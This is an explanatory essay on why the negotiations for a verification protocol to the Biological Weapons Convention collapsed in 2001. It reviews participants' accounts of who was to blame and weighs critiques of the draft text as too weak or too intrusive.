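# Why the Biological Weapons Convention's verification protocol failed: the retrospective assessments

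## The draft protocol and how the negotiations ended

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no formal means of checking whether its members comply. From January 1995 to August 2001, the members met in Geneva to negotiate a legally binding addition, usually called the protocol. It would have required them to report on their relevant laboratories and factories and open them to visits by international staff. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the talks ended within weeks without an agreement. Diplomats and scholars have been explaining the failure ever since, including Jez Littlewood in his book *The Biological Weapons Convention: A Failed Revolution* (2005).

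### A ban without checks

The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents or toxins (poisons that living organisms make) in types and quantities that no medical, protective or other peaceful purpose could justify. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, governments took protective purposes to include research on defences. The convention also bans states from having weapons or delivery equipment designed to use these agents or toxins in war, with no exceptions.

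A flask of anthrax bacteria can be lawful in one laboratory and a violation in another, depending on what its owners intend to do with it. Arms controllers call such material dual use. Tucker's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* gives further reasons why this treaty is harder to monitor than those on nuclear or chemical arms. A chemical arsenal takes tons of agent, whereas a small amount of a pathogen can matter militarily, and a continuous fermenter can grow that amount from a seed culture in days. Advanced drug plants flush their tanks and pipes with hot water and germ-killing chemicals, which could remove every trace of a pathogen within hours.

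The treaty's drafters did not try to solve these problems. Borrie, in *The Limits of Modest Progress*, traces the convention to the Nixon administration's judgment that a germ arms race did not serve American interests. Western governments at the time saw little military value in biological weapons, and the Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its soil, so the negotiators settled for a ban without inspection. Under Article VI, a state that suspected another of breaking the ban could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members held vetoes.

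Two weapons programmes made the convention's lack of verification hard to ignore. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme even though it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and caused an outbreak among residents. Moscow blamed tainted meat and admitted the truth only in 1992. Iraq built its programme after signing the convention but before ratifying it, and UN inspectors began to investigate the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. To address the lack of verification, the parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information about their laboratories and extended the exchange in 1991, but it was not legally binding.

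### VEREX and the mandate

In September 1991 the Third Review Conference (the parties hold one roughly every five years) set up a group of government experts, soon known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint only. According to the *Report* of the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts (1993), the experts divided the work over four meetings. They drew up a list of measures in the spring of 1992, examined each one that winter, evaluated them in the early summer of 1993 and wrote up the results that September.

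The list contained 21 measures. Some, such as surveillance of scientific publications, compulsory declarations and satellite observation, needed no access to a site. Others, such as staff interviews, sampling, audits of records and permanent monitoring by instruments, took place inside a plant. The experts assessed how well each measure could distinguish permitted from prohibited work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets. They also tried out five combinations of measures but said they were not proposing any of them as a verification system.

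The VEREX experts agreed that no single measure could establish whether a state was complying with the treaty. Some combinations of measures might work better than the same measures used separately, although some weaknesses would remain and a few might get worse. The experts concluded that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention, and that the measures could raise confidence "to varying degrees" by making states' activities more open. This conclusion, which VEREX adopted by consensus, fell well short of a finding that the convention was verifiable.

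A majority of the parties then asked for a special conference to consider the report. According to the BWC Special Conference's *Draft Final Report* (1994), 79 parties took part in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994, with Tibor Tóth, the Hungarian ambassador who had also chaired VEREX, as president. They created the Ad Hoc Group, which was open to every party and took decisions by consensus. Dando and Whitby (2024), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, quote the central instruction in its mandate, to consider "appropriate measures, including possible verification measures", for inclusion "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument.

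The mandate had four elements:

- definitions of terms and objective criteria, such as lists of dangerous agents;
- measures to build confidence and transparency;
- a system of measures to promote compliance;
- measures to carry out Article X of the convention, which promises members cooperation in the peaceful uses of biology.

Each element had a "Friend of the Chair", a delegate who led the detailed talks on it. In 1996, an Iranian delegate led the talks on definitions and a British delegate led those on compliance (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1996). The compliance measures were to be reliable and as non-intrusive as possible while still working effectively.

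Accounts differ on how far the mandate called for verification in the strict sense. Dando and Whitby, who took part in a University of Bradford project that supplied the negotiators with papers, hold that the group wanted to increase confidence over time through openness and never sought a "verification" protocol. Tucker likewise wrote that the protocol's designers did not expect it to detect violations as reliably as the nuclear and chemical treaties do.

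### From rolling text to composite text

The Ad Hoc Group met 24 times. About 55 states took an active part, well under half of the convention's members. In 1996 the Fourth Review Conference urged the group to finish as soon as possible, and delegations came to treat the Fifth, due in November 2001, as the deadline.

From the summer of 1997, negotiators worked on a rolling text, a single draft that they revised at each session, putting square brackets around every passage still in dispute. The BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Rolling Text of a Protocol to the Convention* opened with a note that it did "not imply agreement on the scope or content". Borrie recalled that the draft had thousands of brackets at one stage. It eventually reached 343 pages. By early 2001 governments were still divided over export controls, definitions and what states should have to declare, and many delegations thought that line-by-line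 bargaining could make no further progress.

Tóth, now chairman of the Ad Hoc Group, had been consulting delegations privately and circulating possible compromises. South Africa and the European Union asked him for a complete text, and on 30 March 2001 he issued the composite text, also called the chairman's text. It had 210 pages, with 30 articles, three annexes and nine appendices. *The Composite Protocol Text* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compared it with the rolling text passage by passage and found that Tóth had mostly kept the unbracketed wording and compromised on the rest. He did this even on individual microbes, keeping one of two disputed *Brucella* species on the list of human pathogens and dropping the other.

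### What the composite text contained

The draft protocol relied on declarations, visits and investigations. Brugger's *Executive Summary of the Chairman's Text* sets out its provisions article by article. On joining, a state would have declared any offensive biological weapons programme it had run between 1946 and the date the BWC took effect for it, along with its defensive work over the previous ten years. By 30 April every year after that, it would have declared its biodefence programme, its maximum-containment laboratories (the most secure type, for the most dangerous pathogens) and other sites that met set criteria. A high-containment laboratory, one security level down, had to be declared only if it exceeded 100 square metres and did certain work, such as making vaccines or genetically modifying a listed agent. The declarations concentrated on what a state was able to do because, as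 Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) explain in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, a small culture grows so fast that the quantity in stock on a given day reveals little.

The draft protocol provided for visits that required no accusation. International staff would have visited declared sites, picked at random, to check that declarations were accurate and to encourage states to prepare them carefully. Governments could also have invited the staff in for technical help. If another state or the head of the new organisation found a declaration unclear, and letters and meetings did not resolve the matter, staff could have made a clarification visit. The text limited the number of visits and gave the host wide rights to protect secrets.

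An investigation would have started from a specific allegation by a member state. A field investigation would have dealt with the suspected use of biological weapons or a suspicious outbreak of disease, with up to 30 inspectors working for up to 30 days. A facility investigation would have sent up to 25 people to a particular site for at most 84 hours. The organisation's Executive Council could have approved or stopped an investigation under voting rules that varied with the case. During an investigation, the host could have used "managed access", for example by shrouding sensitive equipment, but would then have been expected to make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in another way.

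The export and cooperation clauses were a response to developing countries' demands for more trade and technology in return for these burdens. States would have had to review their export controls, report on them, and ensure that the dual-use goods they sold were used only for permitted purposes. Contemporary summaries disagree on whether reporting data on exports of items such as fermenters was compulsory, as Brugger describes it, or voluntary, as Zanders and colleagues do. The draft left out two demands of some developing states, a common export-control system and a procedure for overturning refusals to sell. It would have committed members to help one another with disease surveillance and biotechnology research, and set up a Cooperation Committee to review how they did so.

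The draft protocol would have created an Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons to carry it out, with a staff of about 250 in The Hague or Geneva. Its design followed that of the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty many delegations took as their model. All members would have met once a year, a council of 51 states would have handled compliance concerns, and a secretariat would have collected declarations and sent out the teams. The protocol needed 65 ratifications, spread across the world's regions, to take effect.

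### July 2001 to November 2002

Delegates first discussed the composite text at the session of April and May 2001. China and several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of developing countries, said they would rather keep working from the rolling text. The United States welcomed the chairman's effort but said the text did not meet its basic concerns. The new administration of George W. Bush was meanwhile reviewing the whole US policy on the protocol.

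The last session opened on 23 July. In its first two days, statements on behalf of more than 50 states backed the composite text as the basis for a final deal, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2002). On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would be "unable to support the current text, even with changes" (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He argued that the protocol would do little to deter cheating and would put defence and business secrets at risk, and that methods which had worked for other weapons did not suit biology. He said the United States would come back with different ideas.

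Most governments were unwilling to continue without the United States and turned to writing a report on the Ad Hoc Group's work. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, write that delegates agreed on most of the report, including that the group's mandate remained valid, but deadlocked over whether it should blame the United States, even indirectly. The session ended on 17 August with no report and no date for another meeting, though the group still formally existed.

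Its future now depended on the Fifth Review Conference, which opened on 19 November, weeks after the attacks of 11 September and the mailing of anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. John Bolton, the US under secretary of state for arms control, first accused six countries by name of running biological weapons programmes. He also presented the promised alternatives, including national criminal laws, a code of conduct for scientists and UN investigations of suspicious outbreaks. By the final day, 7 December, delegates had agreed on most of a closing declaration.

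About two hours before the conference was due to end, the American delegation proposed new wording that would terminate the Ad Hoc Group's mandate in exchange for annual meetings of the parties, which could call on experts but not negotiate. No other country wanted to end the mandate. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reported that Bolton told reporters the last day is "when you negotiate" and that Washington had signalled the move for weeks. A European official said it came "out of the blue", and the United States had not mentioned it at a meeting of Western delegations that day. The European Union's members refused to meet with the Americans in the Western Group and met on their own. Rissanen's *Left in Limbo* (2002) noted that a quarrel over the group's future was foreseeable even if the suspension was not. A State Department official told Brugger that the dispute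 over naming violators would have blocked the declaration anyway and that the Europeans used the American proposal as a pretext. Tóth, who was presiding, suspended the conference for a year to avoid outright failure.

In September 2002 the United States proposed cutting the resumed session to half a day, just long enough to schedule another conference for 2006. Tóth went from delegation to delegation seeking more, and on 15 November the parties accepted a small programme. They would meet for a week each year from 2003 to 2005, after two-week meetings of experts, to discuss topics such as national laws, the security of pathogens and disease surveillance. Borrie observed that this ruled out any formal return to the protocol. But the parties did not abolish the 1994 mandate. In 2022 they set up a new working group with compliance and verification on its agenda, and the group's *Draft final report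 of the Working Group* (2025) specifies that the group does not replace or change that mandate.

The retrospective assessments address three questions. The first is whether the United States, which ended the talks, caused the collapse alone or whether the states that had resisted strong measures for years were also responsible. The second is whether the composite text was worth having, given that critics attacked it both as too weak to catch a violator and as too intrusive for legitimate laboratories. The third is whether any system of declarations and inspections can verify a ban on weapons that a state can grow in an ordinary vaccine plant.

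## What participants say caused the collapse

Outsiders could not normally watch the negotiations in Geneva, so the debate over blame relies largely on participants' accounts. Those who have written about the talks include two American delegates, a New Zealand negotiator, an Australian scientific adviser and a UN staff member who supported the talks. They agree on much of what happened but disagree on whether a deal was still possible when the United States rejected the draft.

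### Littlewood and the unfinished deal

Jez Littlewood joined the talks' secretariat as an intern in 1998, stayed on as contract staff until 2002, and had access to every official session from July 1998 onwards. Tucker (2005) reviewed the resulting book in *Biological Weapons Breakdown* and called it a definitive account.

Littlewood sorts governments into "reformists" and "minimalists", broadly those that wanted strong checks on compliance and those that wanted as few as possible. He calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure. In his view, the American decision came from the Bush administration's return to a standard that Washington applied in the early 1990s, under which imperfect verification was worse than none, and not from the draft's flaws. Tucker adds that the return to that standard angered many delegations, because American negotiators had earlier insisted on keeping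 the word "verification" out of the talks.

Littlewood also blames China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia. He argues that they claimed to support the protocol while slowing the talks and weakening the text, and that they secretly welcomed the American rejection they condemned in public.

He also writes that the draft "was not a done deal waiting for U.S. approval". When the Ad Hoc Group met in July 2001, no delegation accepted the whole composite text and none rejected it, but 28 states asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory, and threatened to withhold consensus. These requests show that much work remained. They are weaker evidence that delegates could not have finished it, since governments entering a final round often ask for more than they expect to get.

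Tucker's main complaints about Littlewood's book were that dividing governments into reformists and minimalists did little to explain how the negotiation moved, and that Littlewood, watching from Geneva, could not see why American policy swung from supporting the talks in 1994 to ending them in 2001. Explaining that change would require knowledge of the rivalries between the Defense, State and Commerce departments, and of John Bolton's part in the decision, which Littlewood neglects. The complaints are connected because the United States, the government that mattered most, changed its mind twice in a decade and so does not fit a fixed label.

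### The bargain of 1994

Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the decisive mistake was the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which was set seven years before the collapse and made failure inevitable. Kenneth Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 until February 2001, a month before the composite text appeared. Because the mandate needed consensus, each camp got the element it wanted: the West got compliance measures, Russia got definitions and criteria, and the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) got peaceful cooperation under Article X. Ward calls the Russian and NAM elements Trojan horses. He writes that Western diplomats saw the danger but told themselves they would deal with it later.

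Donald Mahley, who led the American delegation and announced the rejection, agrees about the mandate. In *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations* (2010), he recalls that one group of states thought it was negotiating a security agreement while another thought it was negotiating access to technology. He thinks this split alone would have made success nearly impossible.

Some negotiators in January 1995 expected to finish before the review conference of late 1996, encouraged by the recent success of the chemical weapons talks, according to The Trench's *Reflections of a negotiator on the BTWC Ad Hoc Group*. It introduces a 2022 history of the talks by Robert Mathews, scientific adviser to Australian delegations from 1984 to 2017. The negotiators' optimism does not refute Ward, but it suggests that the mandate seemed more clearly fatal in hindsight than it did in 1995.

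### Definitions and thresholds

Ward's strongest evidence concerns Russia, which proposed in July 1995 that the protocol define more than a dozen of the convention's terms, including "biological weapon", "hostile purposes" and "armed conflict". A Canadian delegate asked, with some irony, whether the Soviet Union had broken the convention because it did not know what the terms meant.

Russia also wanted threshold quantities for pathogens and toxins. A facility that held less than the threshold would have counted as compliant, and one that held more would have come under suspicion. This would have replaced the convention's test of purpose with a test of amount. A state could have kept a small stock of anthrax for a weapons programme without being challenged, and grown more when it wanted to. Mahley (2009) acknowledges that a large enough stock of a classic agent would prove a weapons programme,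 but because agents reproduce, nobody could say where the lower limit should lie, even after six years of talks.

Russia also tried to narrow the investigations. It first proposed that only the UN Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise an investigation. A later Russian plan replaced this with a long review by experts and member states, and barred evidence from defectors. Russia opposed any investigation of suspicious outbreaks, and when the Americans brought up Sverdlovsk, its delegates again blamed tainted meat, an explanation President Yeltsin had already abandoned.

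Ward infers that Moscow was protecting an illegal programme. The Russian delegation said it wanted definitions to clarify the convention's scope. Borrie, who negotiated for New Zealand, agrees with Ward that the Russian definitions would have undermined the ban by narrowing it. His agreement adds support from a second delegation for Ward's view of the proposals' effect, but it does not establish Moscow's motive.

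### Export controls

The dispute with the NAM was about two articles of the convention. Western governments refused some exports, citing Article III, which forbids members to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Developing countries condemned those refusals under Article X, which promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

Ward says that Iran, India, Pakistan and China were the main architects of a plan to put export decisions under common rules. An exporting state would have had to grant a licence whenever the receiving state gave assurances of peaceful use. A state that was refused a licence could have appealed to a panel of independent experts, whose majority vote would have bound the exporter. The plan would also have abolished the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinate their export controls. Ward objected that an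 exporter could win an appeal only by proving that the buyer had a weapons programme, so it would have had to either reveal secret intelligence and how it was obtained or make the sale.

The sponsors saw this as a matter of equal treatment. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, summarises a paper in which nine of them accepted that states could use discretion over exports but argued that arbitrary refusals denied members their rights under the convention. Italy asked in reply whether any of the sponsors would let an international body overturn a refusal it had made for its own security.

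Tóth tried to find a compromise and described the result as half a loaf. Western governments disliked it too. The European Union opposed even a clause under which states "may consult" one another about transfers, because it might open national decisions to challenge. Ward's account omits this Western opposition and presents the NAM as making the radical demands while the West shows flexibility.

His claims about some of the NAM's other proposals are better supported. In 1999 its members proposed that the new organisation cut its random visits to declared sites when requests for technical help exceeded the plan for the year, to make room for those requests. With enough requests, there would have been no random visits. NAM states also wanted richer members to be legally required to help pay for laboratories and vaccine plants in developing countries.

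### A divided Washington

The American delegates write openly about their own government's divisions. Ward describes two camps in Washington. One wanted a protocol modelled on the chemical weapons treaty, and the other wanted a much smaller one, with few declarations but strong investigations. Between 1995 and 2000 American policy drifted from the smaller version towards a mixture of the two. The European Union kept pressing for the first camp's version, hoping its sympathisers in Washington would eventually win. As a result, Ward writes, the United States could not lead and the Western Group could not mount a united response to Russia and the hard-line NAM states.

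Mahley says nobody resolved the argument because the protocol was "never a priority objective for senior political leadership" and cabinet-level officials rarely discussed it. In the chemical weapons talks, by contrast, the most senior officials had forced the departments to settle their disputes. On the protocol, American agencies worked out why other countries' proposals would fail and the delegation passed on the criticism, but the agencies seldom tried to devise something better. The delegation therefore never took control of the negotiation's direction.

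Some American officials made this worse. Mahley says they told other delegations directly that the United States might reconsider its position if negotiators in Geneva rejected it. Other governments then held out for concessions that never came. American drug companies gave the protocol lukewarm support at best, and without their backing the Senate was unlikely to ratify it.

These admissions deserve some weight because they do not help Mahley's case. He defends the rejection as correct and writes that "there was never an effective outcome available", however well Washington had behaved. His account of the talks cannot establish that conclusion, which depends on his belief that biology advances too fast, and is too easy to hide, for a treaty of this kind to police.

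Borrie is harsher about the American role. He writes that American positions on declarations, visits and investigations helped to dilute the draft that Washington then rejected as too weak. Rissanen reports, for example, that the United States had tried to limit declarations of biodefence work to research and development, and that the European Union regretted that the composite text covered only some of the relevant activities. Borrie also thinks that American delegates gave hard-line Non-Aligned Movement states an easy excuse by defending export controls while questioning even modest offers of assistance.

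Yet he says it would be wrong to hold the United States "solely or even largely" responsible. The other countries could in principle have continued without it, but they stopped because many of them had misgivings about a system that would not cover the United States and its large biotechnology industry. That reason weakens his defence of Washington, because it means the American withdrawal removed much of the protocol's value to everyone else.

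### Would American support have been enough?

Tucker claims that the protocol's opponents could not have blocked it outright if the Bush administration had backed it. Ward maintains that deadlock was certain whatever Washington did, and that Western governments would have had to accept a harmful text or abandon the talks.

Tucker's claim is hard to reconcile with other parts of his review. He notes that the consensus rule let any state block an agreement, and he calls it an open question whether the talks could have succeeded in August 2001. He must therefore mean that China, Iran or Russia would have found a veto too politically damaging once they stood alone. There was some precedent for this. Ward says that chairmen's texts had broken similar deadlocks over chemical weapons and nuclear testing, after China and hard-line NAM states had won further concessions. He thought the dissatisfaction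 in 2001 was wider and deeper, though.

Ward's main evidence is a joint statement of 4 May 2001, in which China, Iran, Pakistan and others called on the Ad Hoc Group to return immediately to the rolling text. He writes that with this statement, Tóth's attempt to force an endgame "had clearly failed".

Rissanen, who followed the session for the Acronym Institute, described something less final. Seven states signed the statement. India and Mexico, which often sided with them, did not, and some forty states wanted to work from the composite text. On 7 May Iran said it would discuss Tóth's proposals if the rolling text remained as a "safety net". By the time the session closed on 11 May, delegations were in practice negotiating on the composite text, and Tóth called the session "surprisingly constructive". Ward, who had left the delegation by then, overstates the statement's importance, since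 its sponsors softened their position within days.

The same report also offers little support for Tucker's optimism. Six issues remained open with 25 negotiating days left. Tóth said the sides were still "very far apart" on exports. They had only repeated their positions on the protocol's entry into force. Iran wanted to wait for 50 named states with advanced biotechnology to ratify, and John Walker of the British Foreign Office expressed "great doubts" about how Iran had chosen the states.

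*Washington and the BWC Protocol Negotiation* (2001), a CBW Conventions Bulletin editorial written in March, outlined a trade of concessions that might produce a deal. Iran and its allies would give way on export controls, Russia on definitions and thresholds, China on declarations, and the West on cooperation. Washington would then have to choose between leading the way to an agreement and taking the blame for failure. In June, Sims judged in *Four Decades of Missed Opportunities to Strengthen the BWC* (2001) that most of the fifty or so regular participants were broadly ready to conclude the negotiations.

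Nobody found out whether the hold-outs would make that trade. The US delegation had said almost nothing in the formal meetings that spring, which gave them a reason not to. Iran complained that it could not make concessions only to see the whole effort undone "at the last stage", and a government that expects the United States to reject a treaty has little reason to reveal its final terms. The positions of May 2001 are therefore poor evidence of what Iran or China would have accepted if the United States had wanted a deal. Ward and Tucker are both more certain than the record allows. An agreement in August 2001 seems possible but unlikely, and would have been more likely with American leadership.

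More testimony from participants would not settle the matter. Delegates can report what other governments said in Geneva, but they seldom know the least those governments would have accepted. None of these authors worked for Russia, China or Iran, and Ward admits that Chinese and Iranian motives were "obscure and open to various interpretations". They also wrote after the event, when some had a decision to defend and others had to account for years of lost work. The instructions Moscow, Beijing and Tehran gave their delegates, or the records of Washington's policy review, would be better evidence.

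### What states did afterwards

If Bolton and his colleagues had been the whole obstacle, a new president might have reversed their decision, but Barack Obama did not. Tucker, in *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*, quotes Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, telling the parties in December 2009 that a legally binding protocol "would not achieve meaningful verification or greater security". BWPP (2018), a daily report on the convention's meetings by the BioWeapons Prevention Project, found that the United States was still by far the most vocal opponent of new talks and that its policy had changed little since 2001. This continuity supports Ward and Mahley, who describe American doubts that went well beyond one administration. It is limited evidence, however, because declining to revive a failed negotiation is easier for a government than ending one in progress.

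By contrast, according to The Trench's *Days of Future Past*, Russia proposed at a meeting of experts in August 2014 to resume negotiations on a legally binding protocol, with an international organisation to run it. Russia may have changed its mind about inspections, or it may have judged the offer safe because it expected the United States to refuse. Britain presented a paper reflecting on the protocol talks to the 2019 meeting of experts (BWPP 2019).

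The American position shifted in 2022, when the review conference created the current Working Group. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote a statement that no issue would be "off the table" in the group, including verification and legally binding measures. The United States went along with this, which was a real change from 2018, though it had agreed only to discuss verification. At the group's August 2026 session, American delegates raised questions about the term "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

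That report names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In 2024 many states wanted to hold a special conference the following year to set up two new bodies, one to review science and technology and one to promote peaceful cooperation. According to CBW Events (2025), Russia abruptly stopped the plan. This is consistent with Littlewood's suspicion that some governments hid behind the American refusal in 2001, but it does not prove it, because relations between Russia and the West have worsened so much since then.

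The Working Group also decides by consensus, and some of the old disputes continue there. Exporters still want sole control over what they sell, and importers still want a remedy when they are refused. Even so, by the end of the August session delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had also settled almost all of the disputed list of topics that future discussions of verification might cover. These agreements remain provisional until delegates accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

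The group's last scheduled session before the 2027 review conference opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish its work. In a video message that day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

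## Judgments on the draft text: too weak or too intrusive

The dispute over the composite text's strength is easier to judge than the dispute over blame, because anyone can check claims about the text against the text itself. Some critics thought it too weak and others too intrusive. The United States made both complaints in its statement of 25 July 2001.

### The American case

Mahley's first complaint was that the draft would not help verify compliance. In the speech text published by USINFO, he said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of sites with some relevance to the convention, and that the list kept changing. Declarations would therefore cover an almost random selection of them, and international staff would visit only a random sample of that selection. Mahley called this "twice-removed randomness". He added that most visits would be to the countries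 least likely to be building weapons, because most of the world's biological work is done there.

Mahley's second complaint was that the draft would endanger company secrets and American biodefence. Visitors to a drug plant might work out its capacity and then the size of the firm's market, or notice an equipment layout that cut production costs. A company could conceal these things, but Mahley thought that heavy concealment would give competitors and hostile governments an excuse for false accusations. He said that biodefence declarations detailed enough to cover everything would expose secrets, but that exemptions to protect them would also let a violator hide its work.

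In *Allergic Reaction*, published that summer, the biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg called the administration's reasons inconsistent. But a measure can be both too intrusive and too weak, because it can heavily burden every state that declares its sites and still do little good if it fails to expose the few that hide something. Inspectors can also see an honest factory's trade secrets, while a violator with two weeks' notice can remove the evidence.

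The complaints that the draft was too weak and too intrusive conflict over access. A host that can stop visitors from seeing anything incriminating can also stop them from seeing most of its trade secrets. Mahley answered that visitors might still infer the secrets from what they saw. His case is therefore coherent, but whether it is right depends on how large the harms and benefits would have been.

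### Declarations and visits

The draft required states to declare only some relevant sites. It covered biodefence sites, high-security laboratories, larger laboratories for plant diseases, vaccine plants and some other producers. It also covered sites that worked with a listed agent if they produced it above a set capacity, modified its genes or turned it into an aerosol. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, collected national estimates of how many sites would be declared. Canada expected to declare 30 to 50, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries 50 between them. Pearson, Dando and Sims argued that the selection was far from random because negotiators had picked the most relevant sites.

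In *An Impractical Protocol*, Alan Zelicoff doubted that the selection would catch the right countries. He was a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, and had been a delegate to the talks until 1999. He asked whether Iran, Syria, Libya and North Korea handled dangerous organisms in the kind of high-security laboratory that a state would have to declare, and whether they would declare one if they had it. In asking the first question, he overlooked the rule on listed agents, which applied whatever a laboratory's safety standards. The second question is harder to answer, since declarations depend on the honesty of the state making them.

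The draft allowed at most 120 visits of all kinds worldwide each year, of which 60 to 90 would have been random. A country that declared sites would have received at least two random visits every five years and no more than seven in any one year. No site would have had more than three in five years. A team of up to four people would have stayed at most two days, after 14 days' notice. The host would have decided how much the team saw and would have operated any cameras, and the team could not have taken samples.

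If a country declared 140 sites and received seven random visits a year, each site would have a 5 per cent chance of a visit in any given year and about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one over ten years. If a team noticed something wrong on one in ten visits to a guilty site (an invented figure), that site's chance of exposure would be 0.5 per cent a year and about 5 per cent over the decade. The chance would be lower in a country with more declared sites, because the limit of seven visits a year would stay the same.

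Random visits would therefore have caught few violators, but their supporters hoped they would drive weapons work out of commercial plants. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, who thought a commercial plant was the ideal place for a government to hide a weapons programme because it could easily explain its purchases of equipment. He expected that a government that had to declare the plant would move the work to a secret site rather than risk a visit, and that buying equipment would be harder there. This is plausible for a cautious government, but the gain depends on intelligence agencies finding the secret site.

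The same arithmetic makes the burden on industry look small. In the illustration, at least 133 of the 140 sites would have no random visit in a given year, and visits would take up at most 14 days across the whole country. Pearson and colleagues estimated that companies in a country with many declared sites would receive perhaps four visits a year, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration carries out some 22,000 inspections. That comparison addresses inconvenience but not secrecy, since the agency's inspectors work for the American government. Rosenberg points out, though, that countries importing American medicines also send inspectors to the plants that make them. The limit of seven visits thus supports Mahley's claim that visits would catch few cheats, but weakens his claim that they would heavily burden honest companies.

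### Votes on investigations

Zelicoff would have dropped visits and kept only investigations of specific allegations. Mock inspections in the United States had persuaded him that visits could leave inspectors less sure than before that an innocent plant was innocent. But the draft's investigations also disappointed him, because he thought 26 states could block a request to investigate another country. The voting rules in the 51-member Executive Council depended on the kind of violation alleged and where it was said to have happened.

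| Request | Rule | Votes needed if all 51 members vote |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of weapons on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop |
| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a simple majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop |
| Suspicious outbreak on the accuser's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop |
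| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Needs approval by a simple majority | 26 to approve |
| Suspected facility | Needs approval by a simple majority | 26 to approve |

Zelicoff's figure is correct if every member votes, but it may be too high, because Pearson and colleagues, summarising the article on investigations, specify that only members "present and voting" counted. If 11 members abstained, 21 votes could stop an investigation of alleged use in another country, and 20 could defeat a request to inspect a facility, since a tie would not be a majority. His figure does not apply to a country that asked for help on its own territory after an attack or a suspicious outbreak.

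He showed only that such a coalition was possible. According to Brugger, African states would have had 11 council seats and West and South Asian states five, so even if both regions had voted together, they would have been ten votes short of 26.

The rules on access were a further weakness. A state could have waited up to 108 hours after notification before letting a team into a suspected facility, although a modern drug plant can clean its tanks within hours. The state would also have had the final say on how much the team saw, and could have refused to let it take samples. Rosenberg argued that a refusal would be revealing. If the draft's procedures had existed when anthrax broke out at Sverdlovsk in 1979, she wrote, a request to investigate would have forced the Soviet Union to defy the treaty openly. Under the composite text, however, the United States would first have had to win a majority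 on the council.

### What to compare the draft with

Pearson and colleagues thought the United States was judging the draft by the wrong test. They wanted to compare it with the convention as it stood, which had only a patchy voluntary exchange of information and no inspections of its own. The UN Secretary-General could investigate an alleged attack, but only if invited by the state concerned. Pearson and colleagues also wanted to judge the draft against the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, which did not mention uncovering illicit activity and in their view aimed at openness.

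Mahley had made a similar point to Congress in September 2000, ten months before the rejection. In testimony that Rosenberg quotes, he said the United States had never judged that the protocol would make the convention "effectively verifiable". It wanted more transparency, which could make cheating harder. In July 2001 he criticised the draft for failing to make the convention effectively verifiable, though he had told Congress that nobody expected it to. A new administration is entitled to set a higher standard, but he presented his objections as long-standing. By Pearson and colleagues' count, the United States had submitted only 16 of the talks' 450 or more working papers, and none of them explained these objections.

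Comparing the draft with the convention alone is right for a government deciding whether to adopt it, provided the comparison includes the harm as well as the benefits. Pearson and colleagues are less convincing on the benefits. They rated the deterrent effect of random visits as "good" and of investigations as "high", but these were their own judgments. They also wrote that a state planning to build weapons would probably not join the protocol, for fear of exposure. Most visits would then go to states that were obeying the ban, as Mahley complained. They replied that no treaty could single out suspects and that the aim was confidence among members. This defends the draft well as a transparency measure but does little to show that it would deter states from building weapons.

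### The chemical weapons model

Mahley called the Chemical Weapons Convention a "seriously flawed" model for the protocol. He argued that the ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need special equipment to handle toxic and corrosive substances. Governments can list and regularly inspect those plants, and an unlisted one would look suspicious. Almost any biological plant of reasonable size, by contrast, could be turned to weapons work. His former deputy, Ward, also thought the chemical treaty was the wrong model. Dando and Whitby report that in 2010 Mahley called it an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations.

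In *Statement of U.S. Representative Donald A. Mahley* (1994), Mahley had already raised this concern, telling the conference that created the Ad Hoc Group that measures to build confidence must suit the particular weapons a treaty bans. But Pearson and colleagues point out that at the same conference he asked for compulsory declarations and visits to facilities, which are central to the chemical treaty.

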